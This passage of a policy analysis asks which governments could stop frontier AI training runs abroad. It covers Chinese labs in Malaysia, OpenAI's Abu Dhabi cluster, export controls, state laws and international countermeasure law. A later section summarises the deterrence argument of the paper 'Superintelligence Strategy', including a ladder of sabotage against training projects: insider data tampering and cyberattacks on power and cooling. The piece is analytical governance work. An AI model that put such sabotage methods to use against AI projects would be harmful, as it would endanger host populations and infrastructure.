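Nobody has published a figure for how much Chinese AI training in Singapore or Malaysia ended because of any of these measures, and there was no good figure for how much took place before them.

The DayOne lease gives some idea of how much computing capacity a single cancellation could affect. Speedmatrix rented 18 megawatts. If all of that power went to B200 servers, it would run about 10,000 chips, which at 40% utilization would need a little over four months to reach 10^26 operations. The real number is probably lower, since cooling takes some of the power, and Speedmatrix may not have filled the space or used B200s. It is also unknown whether the machines were training models, serving users or sitting idle.

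DayOne gave itself 90 days to end the relationship. A tenant could do a lot of training in that time, and could also move elsewhere. If Alibaba were using those machines and found replacements in another country, Malaysia would have lost a customer without reducing Chinese training. The Chinese companies hurrying to reserve capacity in November evidently expected to find some. A fall in Malaysian rentals would therefore be poor evidence that Chinese training had fallen overall.

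The effect on smuggling is nearly as hard to measure. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, so some chips still reached Chinese buyers after Malaysia introduced its permit rule. But C4ADS counted only chips named in public documents, and the purchases don't show whether the chips came through Malaysia or when they entered China. Fewer recorded shipments from Malaysia could mean that the rule worked, that smugglers switched routes, or that they stopped describing the goods accurately.

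Lists of large tenants from before and after each measure would answer some of this. Operators already have most of the information in their contracts and billing records, but Malaysia's proposed disclosures, as Johari described them, would include the number of chips and not who rents them.

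## What home governments can do about training abroad

Singapore and Malaysia could punish smugglers and shut out a few tenants, but the people who decide what Alibaba or OpenAI trains work in Hangzhou and San Francisco. The argument for home-state responsibility assumes that a government can still give these people orders when their machines are abroad. The United States and China both can, and they have often used that power, mostly to keep technology away from each other. There seems to be no public case of either government stopping a training run abroad because the model itself might be dangerous.

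### OpenAI's cluster in Abu Dhabi

The US government has more control over Stargate UAE, a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, than over almost any other foreign site, because the main user and the chips are both American. According to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 will build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it with Nvidia's GB300 systems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the UAE government has influence over the ownership as well as the permits.

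In its entry updated on November 18, 2026, Epoch AI lists the Stargate site's current power as zero and expects the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts between them, to open in December. That forecast relies on a satellite image from November 2025, more than three months before the war with Iran began. In April 2026, a month after the strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a September Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that the first phase would go ahead with better protection against air attack, but the rest of the campus would probably be spread around the country. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

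OpenAI may not do much training at the UAE site. The partners' announcement emphasizes "low latency inferencing", which means answering users quickly, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the wider campus as a base for serving people within 3,200 kilometers. But the same chips can also train models. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will provide as much computing power as about 253,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, those could complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

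### From chip licenses to a list of approved companies

The United States agreed to the project before licensing any chips for it. In the May 2025 framework, the two governments promised to improve customer checks and reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers, according to Reuters.

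The first large license took another six months. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) dates it to November 19, 2025. The Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center, or half of Stargate's first phase. That many chips could still finish a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks. By July 2026 G42 had received only a "first batch" of unstated size.

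Little is public about the conditions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and says that BIS would monitor compliance. G42 (2025) said that its compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips and that it had approval under BIS guidelines. Such systems, as described in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), deal with physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. No published condition concerns what a model trained on the chips could do or requires anyone to test it.

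In July 2026 BIS dropped the license requirement for most of the companies involved. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets eight American companies and their subsidiaries receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. The list includes OpenAI and Oracle, and UAE government agencies are also exempt. BIS restored the general license requirement for the UAE in November, but it shouldn't apply to OpenAI's own purchases as long as the July list still stands.

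G42 and its affiliate Core42 stay on the list only until April 6, 2027, unless they "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define this phrase. Just Security cites reports that Emirati officials promised American investors would own most of G42. Sheikh Tahnoun might still control the company, though, if his shares carried more votes. The deadline matters to OpenAI because the exemption applies only if the recipient and every end user have approval. If G42 owns the chips and loses its place on the list, new deliveries for OpenAI will need permission again.

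The July rule requires approval for all end users and leaves in place the older controls on weapons and military uses. Just Security therefore goes a little too far in arguing that the rule gave G42 "near-unfettered" access and, because the limits on Chinese remote use were conditions of the old licenses, removed those limits. But BIS had long treated cloud customers as buyers of a service, not recipients of chips, so G42 might have argued that a Chinese tenant was not an end user. The November rule closed most of that gap for large Chinese tenants.

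More importantly, the United States has changed how it keeps control. Before July it relied mainly on being the supplier, which let it attach conditions to each license. For OpenAI and Oracle, which are on the list because they have their headquarters in America, it now relies mainly on being their home state. BIS evidently trusts its power over American companies more than it trusts a license held by a foreign one, which would explain why it wants G42 to become American.

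### If the chips were not American

If OpenAI filled the Abu Dhabi buildings with chips made without any American technology, Washington could no longer license the deliveries, refuse spare parts or threaten to block G42's next order. As the home state, it would still have authority over OpenAI, so Congress could require a permit for the training. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president could declare an emergency and forbid OpenAI to do business with G42.

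But those are powers to make new rules, and the existing federal rules would leave a lot uncovered. The November 2026 rule removed model weights from the export control list, so OpenAI could probably move an ordinary commercial model to Abu Dhabi without a license. No federal law requires approval for training. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and their safety test results, regardless of who made the chips.

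Chips free of American technology are also hard to find, so OpenAI couldn't escape American chip controls just by switching to Huawei. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules, because the chips were probably designed or made with American software or equipment.

### Americans who work on training abroad

American export rules also apply to "US persons", who may need a license to support certain foreign activities even if they handle no American goods. The term includes citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law and anyone physically in the United States.

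The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) applied controls on US persons' activities to AI training. According to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, the covered activities include any support, contract or employment by a US person who knows that it may help train a model for a company based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains that the license requirement is narrower than this description suggests, because it comes from older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. An American engineer who maintains servers for Alibaba in Johor would need a license if she knew that the model was for a missile program, but probably not if it was for a shopping assistant.

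These controls can be effective. In October 2022, after BIS restricted American support for advanced chip factories in China, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. A similar rule for frontier training would seriously hinder any lab that relied on American engineers, whichever chips it used, but it wouldn't affect a Chinese lab with no American staff or suppliers.

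The existing controls on US persons do not cover OpenAI's own training in Abu Dhabi, because OpenAI is not training for an embargoed country. The closest thing to a safety rule for that training comes from two American states.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The definition doesn't depend on where the computers are. If OpenAI trained such a model in Abu Dhabi, it would have the same duties as if it had trained the model in Texas. It would have to publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, report on the model before releasing it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

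New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The place of training matters a little more here, because a model trained and used entirely abroad would be outside the act. But OpenAI sells its models to New Yorkers, so this limit would rarely exempt them.

Either law could in principle cover a Chinese company that trained a large enough model in Malaysia and offered it to Americans, though a fine would be hard to collect if the company had no American assets. Neither law requires a permit before training or lets an official order a company to stop. If an OpenAI training run in Abu Dhabi went wrong, California could learn of it from the company's reports, but would then have to persuade the company or the federal government to act.

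### China's advice on chips

Chinese authorities often direct companies without publishing a rule. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for China. When the Trump administration agreed that December to allow sales of the more powerful H200, the authorities asked major companies to consider domestic chips first, according to Asia Times. By early 2026 Beijing still wanted data centers in China to prioritize suppliers such as Huawei.

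This shows that a quiet instruction can stop Alibaba from buying a chip it wants and could lawfully import. A similar instruction could presumably stop it from renting one in Johor, but no published account describes one. The preference for domestic chips has had the opposite effect and is part of the reason many Chinese companies look for Nvidia chips overseas, according to Asia Times.

American policy has worked against itself in much the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased H200 sales to China but kept a presumption of denial for applications to send the same chips to Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia. It also caps sales to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. The rule gives Chinese companies a way to train at home, where Beijing is both host and home state and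 could inspect the work itself. But Beijing has discouraged them from buying H200s, and newer chips are available in Southeast Asia.

### Data and code that leave China

A training run abroad needs data, and Chinese law gives the government a say over some of it. Under rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China relaxed in March 2024, a company needs a government security assessment before it sends abroad:

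- any "important data", a category that covers information whose leak could harm national security or the economy;
- personal information about more than a million people in a year;
- sensitive personal information, such as medical or financial records, about more than 10,000 people in a year.

Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter limits. Smaller transfers of personal information may need only a standard contract or a certificate, and the smallest are exempt.

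The rules apply whether data are sent over a network or carried on a physical drive, so they could have covered the engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives, depending on what the drives held. Computer code would probably need no assessment. Text copied from the public web is a harder case because it contains millions of people's names, and Chinese law still treats personal information as personal after it has been published. On a strict reading, almost every large training run abroad needs approval, but the growth of offshore training suggests that regulators don't insist on this.

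An assessment could in theory delay a dangerous training run, but officials would be checking who might see the data. A model that could help design a pathogen might be trained on scientific papers that raise no privacy problem.

China's proposed export controls come closer to regulating the models. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but would not cover foreigners' use of them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

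A company like Alibaba would apparently need a license to deploy a restricted model on rented servers in Johor, even if all its customers were Malaysian. It wouldn't need one to keep the model in Hangzhou and give the same customers remote access.

When Alibaba trains a model in Johor, it never exports the finished model from China, but its engineers usually have to send training code there, and sometimes an earlier model to build on. If the final control list covers those, the ministry could refuse a license or require safety tests before granting one. The ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse, so requiring tests would fit that aim. It also says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and it has not announced any such test.

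China also regulates models at release. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to assess and register many models before offering them to the public in mainland China, whether they trained them in China or abroad. The assessment mostly covers political content, illegal material and discrimination. The measures don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't limit training runs for models meant for foreign customers.

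### Manus

The Manus case is the best evidence of how far China will go to control an AI company that has left. In March 2025, Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. That summer the company laid off staff in China and rebranded as a Singapore company, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it on December 29 for more than $2 billion.

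China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. Beijing blocked the deal on national security grounds that spring. Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* says the order to reverse it reportedly came from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Meta maintained that the purchase had complied with the law, but by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*).

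In August Manus told users that it would delete some of the data created since the sale. It blamed "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026) and didn't name China. By early September its founders were running it as an independent company again, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). Its ownership was still unsettled, and Tencent was in talks that could make it Manus's largest shareholder.

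Under the headquarters test, Singapore was the home state of Manus when Meta bought it. China acted as the home state anyway and ordered the sale undone, and both companies complied. If Beijing can undo a sale between two companies based abroad, it can probably stop Alibaba, which is still based in China, from training a model in Malaysia. Beijing is also likely to keep treating a lab as Chinese, when that suits it, even if the lab moves its headquarters to escape American controls.

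The Manus case is somewhat weaker evidence about training. Meta was unusually easy to pressure because it earns a lot from Chinese advertisers, and Manus had developed its product in China before it left. The review was also slow. More than seven months passed between the purchase and the announcement to users, which is enough time for two 90-day training runs. A government that wanted to prevent a dangerous run would need to review it before it started.

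### Why the two governments have intervened

The published reasons for these measures, and the uses they have had, look like this:

| Measure | Does it apply to training abroad? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US chip licenses and the UAE list | Yes, if the chips are subject to US rules | Preventing diversion, and relations with the UAE |
| US controls on American persons | Yes, whatever the chips | Weapons and military intelligence |
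| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, for developers they cover | Catastrophic risk |
| China's advice on Nvidia chips | Apparently not to rented chips | Dependence on American suppliers |
| China's data-export rules | Yes, if the data leave China | Privacy and national security |
| China's draft AI export controls | Probably, if listed technology leaves China | Security, including preventing misuse |
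| China's order on Manus | No, it concerned ownership | National security |

Safety and security overlap somewhat. American controls on support for weapons programs partly concern what a model could do, and a license officer could refuse chips for a lab building a tool for designing pathogens. But those controls depend on who will use the model and for what, so they don't cover a company that means no harm and trains something dangerous by accident, which is the case the duty to prevent harm is supposed to cover.

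In the Gulf, the Commerce Department had a good opportunity to add a safety condition. It held up G42's chips for months in 2025 and reportedly approved them only after pressing the UAE to keep its investment promises, according to Just Security. At the same time, it could have asked for a safety test before any run above 10^26 operations. This would have added little burden, since OpenAI says it tests its models anyway. Iranian missiles are the only danger known to have changed the plans for the site.

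Nobody has publicly shown that a particular training run abroad was about to produce a catastrophe, so the two governments may have had nothing to stop. That is a plausible excuse for not halting a run, but a weaker excuse for having no federal procedure for deciding when to halt a run. Both governments have also intervened on less evidence when they thought the other might gain an advantage, as the United States did when it blacklisted Megaspeed.

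### Pressure to act on safety

Host states could ask for more than they do now. The UAE already works with the United States to check who uses the Abu Dhabi campus, and it could ask for a summary of OpenAI's safety tests as a condition of hosting very large training runs. OpenAI has to prepare much of this material for California. Malaysia could ask Chinese tenants for a similar summary, and if Beijing's export controls take effect, a Chinese license could serve as the kind of certificate that seabed miners need from their sponsoring states. A host that asks alone may still lose the business to a neighbor.

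Large markets can put pressure on developers without hosting their training. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based and wherever it trained them. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must normally assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. The pressure falls first on companies, but OpenAI and Alibaba would both rather satisfy one regulator than several, so they might support reviews by their own governments if Europe accepted them. Market pressure wouldn't help with a model that a company never intended to sell in Europe.

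Washington and Beijing are each likely to treat a request from the other as an attempt to slow them down. If Washington asked Beijing to halt a run by Alibaba in Johor, Chinese officials would remember that Washington had been trying to cut off Alibaba's chips for years. The request would be more convincing if the United States accepted the same rule for its own companies, and it could offer to apply the rule to OpenAI's runs in Abu Dhabi. Both governments could agree to tell each other about any run above 10^26 operations that their companies start abroad, and which safety tests they require. The exchange would be uneven for now, because Chinese companies depend on foreign computers much more than OpenAI does. Presidents Biden and Xi set a modest precedent in November 2024, two years after American chip controls began, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use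 nuclear weapons.

A specific warning would probably move a home government faster than a general agreement would. If Indian scientists found that an early version of a model gave usable instructions for making a pathogen, they could show the results to the Chinese government, which could order Alibaba to let government experts repeat the test within days. China would have a selfish reason to do so, since an epidemic that began with a model trained in Malaysia could easily spread there.

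## Which state a rival would press to stop a training run

Suppose India asks China to stop a training run by Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia, and China refuses. India would then look for another government that could stop the run. Malaysia would be an obvious choice, even if India thought China was almost entirely at fault.

India's choice would depend on which state could stop the run, how likely that state is to try, and what India would lose by pressing it. The state India presses may not be the one most to blame, because weakness makes a state easier to press without making it more responsible.

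### Unfriendly acts and countermeasures

An unfriendly but lawful act is called retorsion. Examples in the UN International Law Commission's draft commentary on its 2001 Articles include embargoes, limits on diplomatic relations and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. The target need not have done anything wrong, so India could cut aid to Malaysia over Alibaba's run without proving any breach.

Whether a form of pressure is lawful depends on what the state applying it has promised. World Trade Organization rules restrict both export and import bans but make an exception for essential security interests. Refusing to sell Malaysia advanced chips fits that exception fairly well. The import restrictions BIS has threatened would be harder to defend, since Malaysian furniture has little to do with American security.

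Unlike retorsion, a countermeasure is lawful only after a breach by the target. Article 49 permits countermeasures only against the state responsible for the breach, and only to make it stop or repair the damage. If India suspended a trade agreement with Malaysia to stop the run, it would have to show that Malaysia had broken an obligation to India, perhaps by ignoring a specific warning. Proof that China had failed to supervise Alibaba would justify suspending obligations to China but not to Malaysia.

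A countermeasure against China may still hurt Malaysian businesses, as long as it doesn't violate Malaysia's own rights. In 2008 an arbitral tribunal drew a similar distinction in a case about Mexico's tax on certain soft drinks, which Mexico defended as a response to American treaty violations. It held that the North American trade agreement gave foreign investors rights of their own, which a countermeasure against the United States couldn't take away. A data center operator with rights under an investment treaty might make the same argument.

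Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must also demand that the other state comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they can never involve force. In 1997 the ICJ ruled that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was disproportionate, even though Hungary had broken their treaty first.

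A state that wrongly accuses another of a breach is itself responsible for the countermeasures it takes. This is a serious risk for India while the law on AI training is unsettled, so a careful government would start with retorsion.

### Comparing Malaysia, China and the United States

A simple way to compare targets is to estimate what pressing each one is worth. If stopping the run is worth 100 units to India, the value of pressing a state is:

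100 × chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries − cost to India

The figures below are assumed. They describe a 90-day run that is halfway through, at a single site in Johor, with no other site available to Alibaba.

| State pressed | Chance it tries | Chance it succeeds | Cost to India | Value to India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia (host) | 60% | 80% | 5 | 43 |
| China (home) | 10% | 95% | 20 | −10.5 |
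| United States (supplier) | 50% | 20% | 5 | 5 |

A rival would probably press Malaysia, which can cut the power and depends on foreign trade. In January 2020 India restricted imports of refined palm oil, which traders saw as retaliation for criticism of Indian policy in Kashmir by Malaysia's prime minister, who said his country was too small to retaliate. China has more control over Alibaba than Malaysia does, but it is hard to pressure and could retaliate against India. The United States can't switch off chips that are already running in Johor. It can blacklist the operator or threaten to block its next chip delivery, but the run might finish before either measure had much effect.

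India would therefore press Malaysia. The 60% may be too high, given how little lawful rental Singapore and Malaysia gave up under American pressure. But even at 20%, pressing Malaysia would be worth 11, more than pressing either of the others. At the same cost, China would be the better target only if it were more than about 66% likely to act.

The calculation leaves out fault and the target's losses. If Malaysia lost a large customer and its reputation as a safe place to invest, India would bear none of those losses. The result predicts what a self-interested government would do, which gives small hosts reason to worry, but these omissions are a good reason not to treat it as a recommendation.

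Good evidence could make China the better state for India to approach. If India showed that the model might help someone start an epidemic, China would have its own reasons to stop the run, and sharing the evidence would cost India much less than a trade dispute. Assuming a 60% chance that China tries to stop the run and a cost of 5 to India, approaching China would be worth 52, more than pressing Malaysia.

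### When the run can move to another host

Alibaba could resume the run in Thailand from a saved copy of the unfinished model if it found enough chips there. If there is a 90% chance that it could, Malaysia's chance of actually stopping the run falls from 80% to 8%, and the value of pressing Malaysia falls from 43 to −0.2. The United States, at 5, then becomes the best of the three targets. On these figures, it overtakes Malaysia once the chance that Alibaba could resume the run in Thailand passes about 79%.

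India could press the alternative hosts too. If Thailand and Indonesia were each 60% likely to turn Alibaba away, the chance that Malaysia stopped the run and both neighbors refused it would be 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 17%. Subtracting 15 for pressing all three leaves a value of about 2. The real chance might be lower, since each refusal makes the business more valuable to a country that accepts it.

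A supplier state can avoid this problem because its export rules can apply to every host that wants its chips. If India approached the United States before the chips left the factory, the approach might have a 70% chance of success instead of 20%, and it would be worth 30. So a rival should generally go to the supplier early, and to the host once the machines are running and the tenant has nowhere else to go. If the host could buy good enough chips from Huawei, pressing the United States would achieve little.

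A government that wants to stop OpenAI's training in Abu Dhabi faces a different choice, because the United States is both the home state and the supplier, and the UAE depends on it for chips and military protection. If the UAE were only 5% likely to act against OpenAI, the expected value of pressing it would be −1, even if such action had an 80% chance of stopping the run. A rival that saw no use in pressing either state might consider sabotage.

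### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that great powers already deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A country that had it alone might dominate everyone else or lose control of it. Its rivals would consider either outcome a threat to their survival, so they would disable the project before it was finished. A government that expected this would have less reason to start. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

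"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions that begins with spying on the project. A rival could then sabotage the training secretly, for example by getting an insider to tamper with the data, or openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling system or power supply. Physical strikes come later, and the paper calls them "likely unnecessary". To keep the arrangement stable, it recommends that governments make the ladder clear to each other, build large data centers far from cities, avoid fortifying them, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake.

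*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to several critics. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and doubted that it would deter anyone, because a country that gives up a project is about as badly off as one that loses it in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, and that threats could still push a determined rival toward safer methods and make it spend money on defenses. David Abecassis thinks that AI systems doing their own research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years.

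*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI projects would have to be good enough to keep the technology from terrorists and other private groups, but poor enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if defenses against hacking and covert sabotage became very good, deterrence would depend entirely on missile attacks and be dangerously unstable.

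Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the theory, taking the United States as the leader and China as the attacker:

- There is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attacks.
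- If it did, there is about a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

These multiply to about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show that a theory can fail fairly often even when each step is more likely than not.

### Sabotage in a third country

The debate is mostly about attacks on a rival's own territory. If China attacked OpenAI's machines in Abu Dhabi, it would violate the sovereignty of the UAE, which might have had no say in what OpenAI was training.

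A missile strike would be a use of force against the UAE, whoever rented the machines. Without the UN Security Council's approval, China would have to show that it was acting in self-defense against an armed attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the state using force has to justify it to the council. Lawyers do not currently consider training a model an armed attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that norms will change as governments understand the danger. Even then, the bid for dominance would be American, and it is hard to see why it would justify bombing the UAE.

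A cyberattack might do too little damage to count as a use of force. China could then try to defend it as a countermeasure, but only if the UAE was itself responsible for a breach that injured China. American responsibility would not be enough, because the attack would violate an obligation China owes to the UAE. A finding that host states have no duty to supervise their tenants would therefore give those states some legal protection against this kind of sabotage.

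The host state's people would also suffer much of the harm from an attack. Staff could die in a strike on the building, and an attack on the power supply could affect everyone nearby. The danger is greater in the Gulf, where many power plants also produce drinking water.

Placing the cluster abroad changes Delaney's estimates in both directions. China might be more willing to strike a data center in Abu Dhabi than one in Texas, because an attack on American soil would be much more likely to start a war between nuclear powers. But OpenAI has most of its computing power elsewhere, so losing one foreign site might not delay it by six months, and Washington would have less reason to back down.

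### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The 2026 Iran war shows that a host state can come under attack when another country's technology companies become targets. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Gulf the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two data centers in the UAE and that a drone landing near a third data center, in Bahrain, had damaged it.

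Amazon divides its data centers in a region into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails. In the UAE, two of the three zones failed together. According to NDTV, three large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported serious disruption. The attacks on an American company quickly affected ordinary people in the host country.

Further drone attacks disrupted the service in Bahrain later in March, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes Amazon data centers in both countries as still offline in mid-September.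 Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that some customers had lost their data permanently.

The Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the sites because they supported American military and intelligence networks. The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether the buildings had any military use. Murphy (2026) suggests that Iran may have hit them simply because it could, since data centers are large, fragile and have no air defenses of their own. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, the strikes also fit a wider Iranian aim of hurting America's Gulf allies. All of these explanations could be partly true, but none involves stopping a training run. The attacks are good evidence that data centers are vulnerable in a war, but much weaker evidence that a government would bomb one to stop a model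 from being trained.

Iranian officials also made a broader claim about host states, that any territory "utilized to support aggressors" was a legitimate target, according to Opinio Juris' *Gulf States and Iran* (2026). The Gulf states rejected this. Under the 1974 definition of aggression, according to Opinio Juris, a host is covered only if its territory is actually used to launch attacks, so having a foreign base or a defense agreement is not enough. Iran's strikes inside the Gulf states appear to have violated the UN Charter, according to Just Security, because those states had apparently not allowed attacks from their soil. A state that only rents computers to an American company is less involved in an attack than one that hosts an air base, so it would not be a lawful target either.

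Once a war has begun, a building can still become a lawful target. Under the test in ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026), it must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time. A building used only to train a commercial model would probably fail this test. One also used to process military intelligence might pass, though any attack would be subject to limits on harm to civilians. One tenant could therefore endanger the others in the same building, which gives a host state another reason to keep a list of its large tenants. ICT4Peace finds that the public record doesn't establish that the Amazon sites were lawful targets.

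Iran has since made a more explicit threat. In November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, threatened data centers linked to American companies in the region if the United States resumed its strikes. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet", he told CNN (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He wanted to influence Washington, but the data centers are in countries such as the UAE, within range of Iranian missiles.

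Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, finds no evidence that Iran could cause what Rezaei predicted would be the greatest economic crisis of the century. The article notes that the United States itself should have about half of the world's data center market by 2030. The threat is much more serious for the Gulf states, which have spent heavily to become a center for AI and can't move away from Iran.

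Besides spreading their AI campus across the country, UAE officials are considering underground buildings, drone and missile interceptors, and equipment to jam attackers' electronics, according to The Straits Times. They may put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The current site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

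These defenses make sense against Iran, but *Superintelligence Strategy* advises against fortifying large AI projects. Chinese officials might see an OpenAI cluster inside a mountain as an attempt to put its training beyond their reach. The UAE could reduce that suspicion by letting foreign inspectors check what the machines are doing. It would have to control access to their findings, because a detailed report on the site would help Iran plan an attack.
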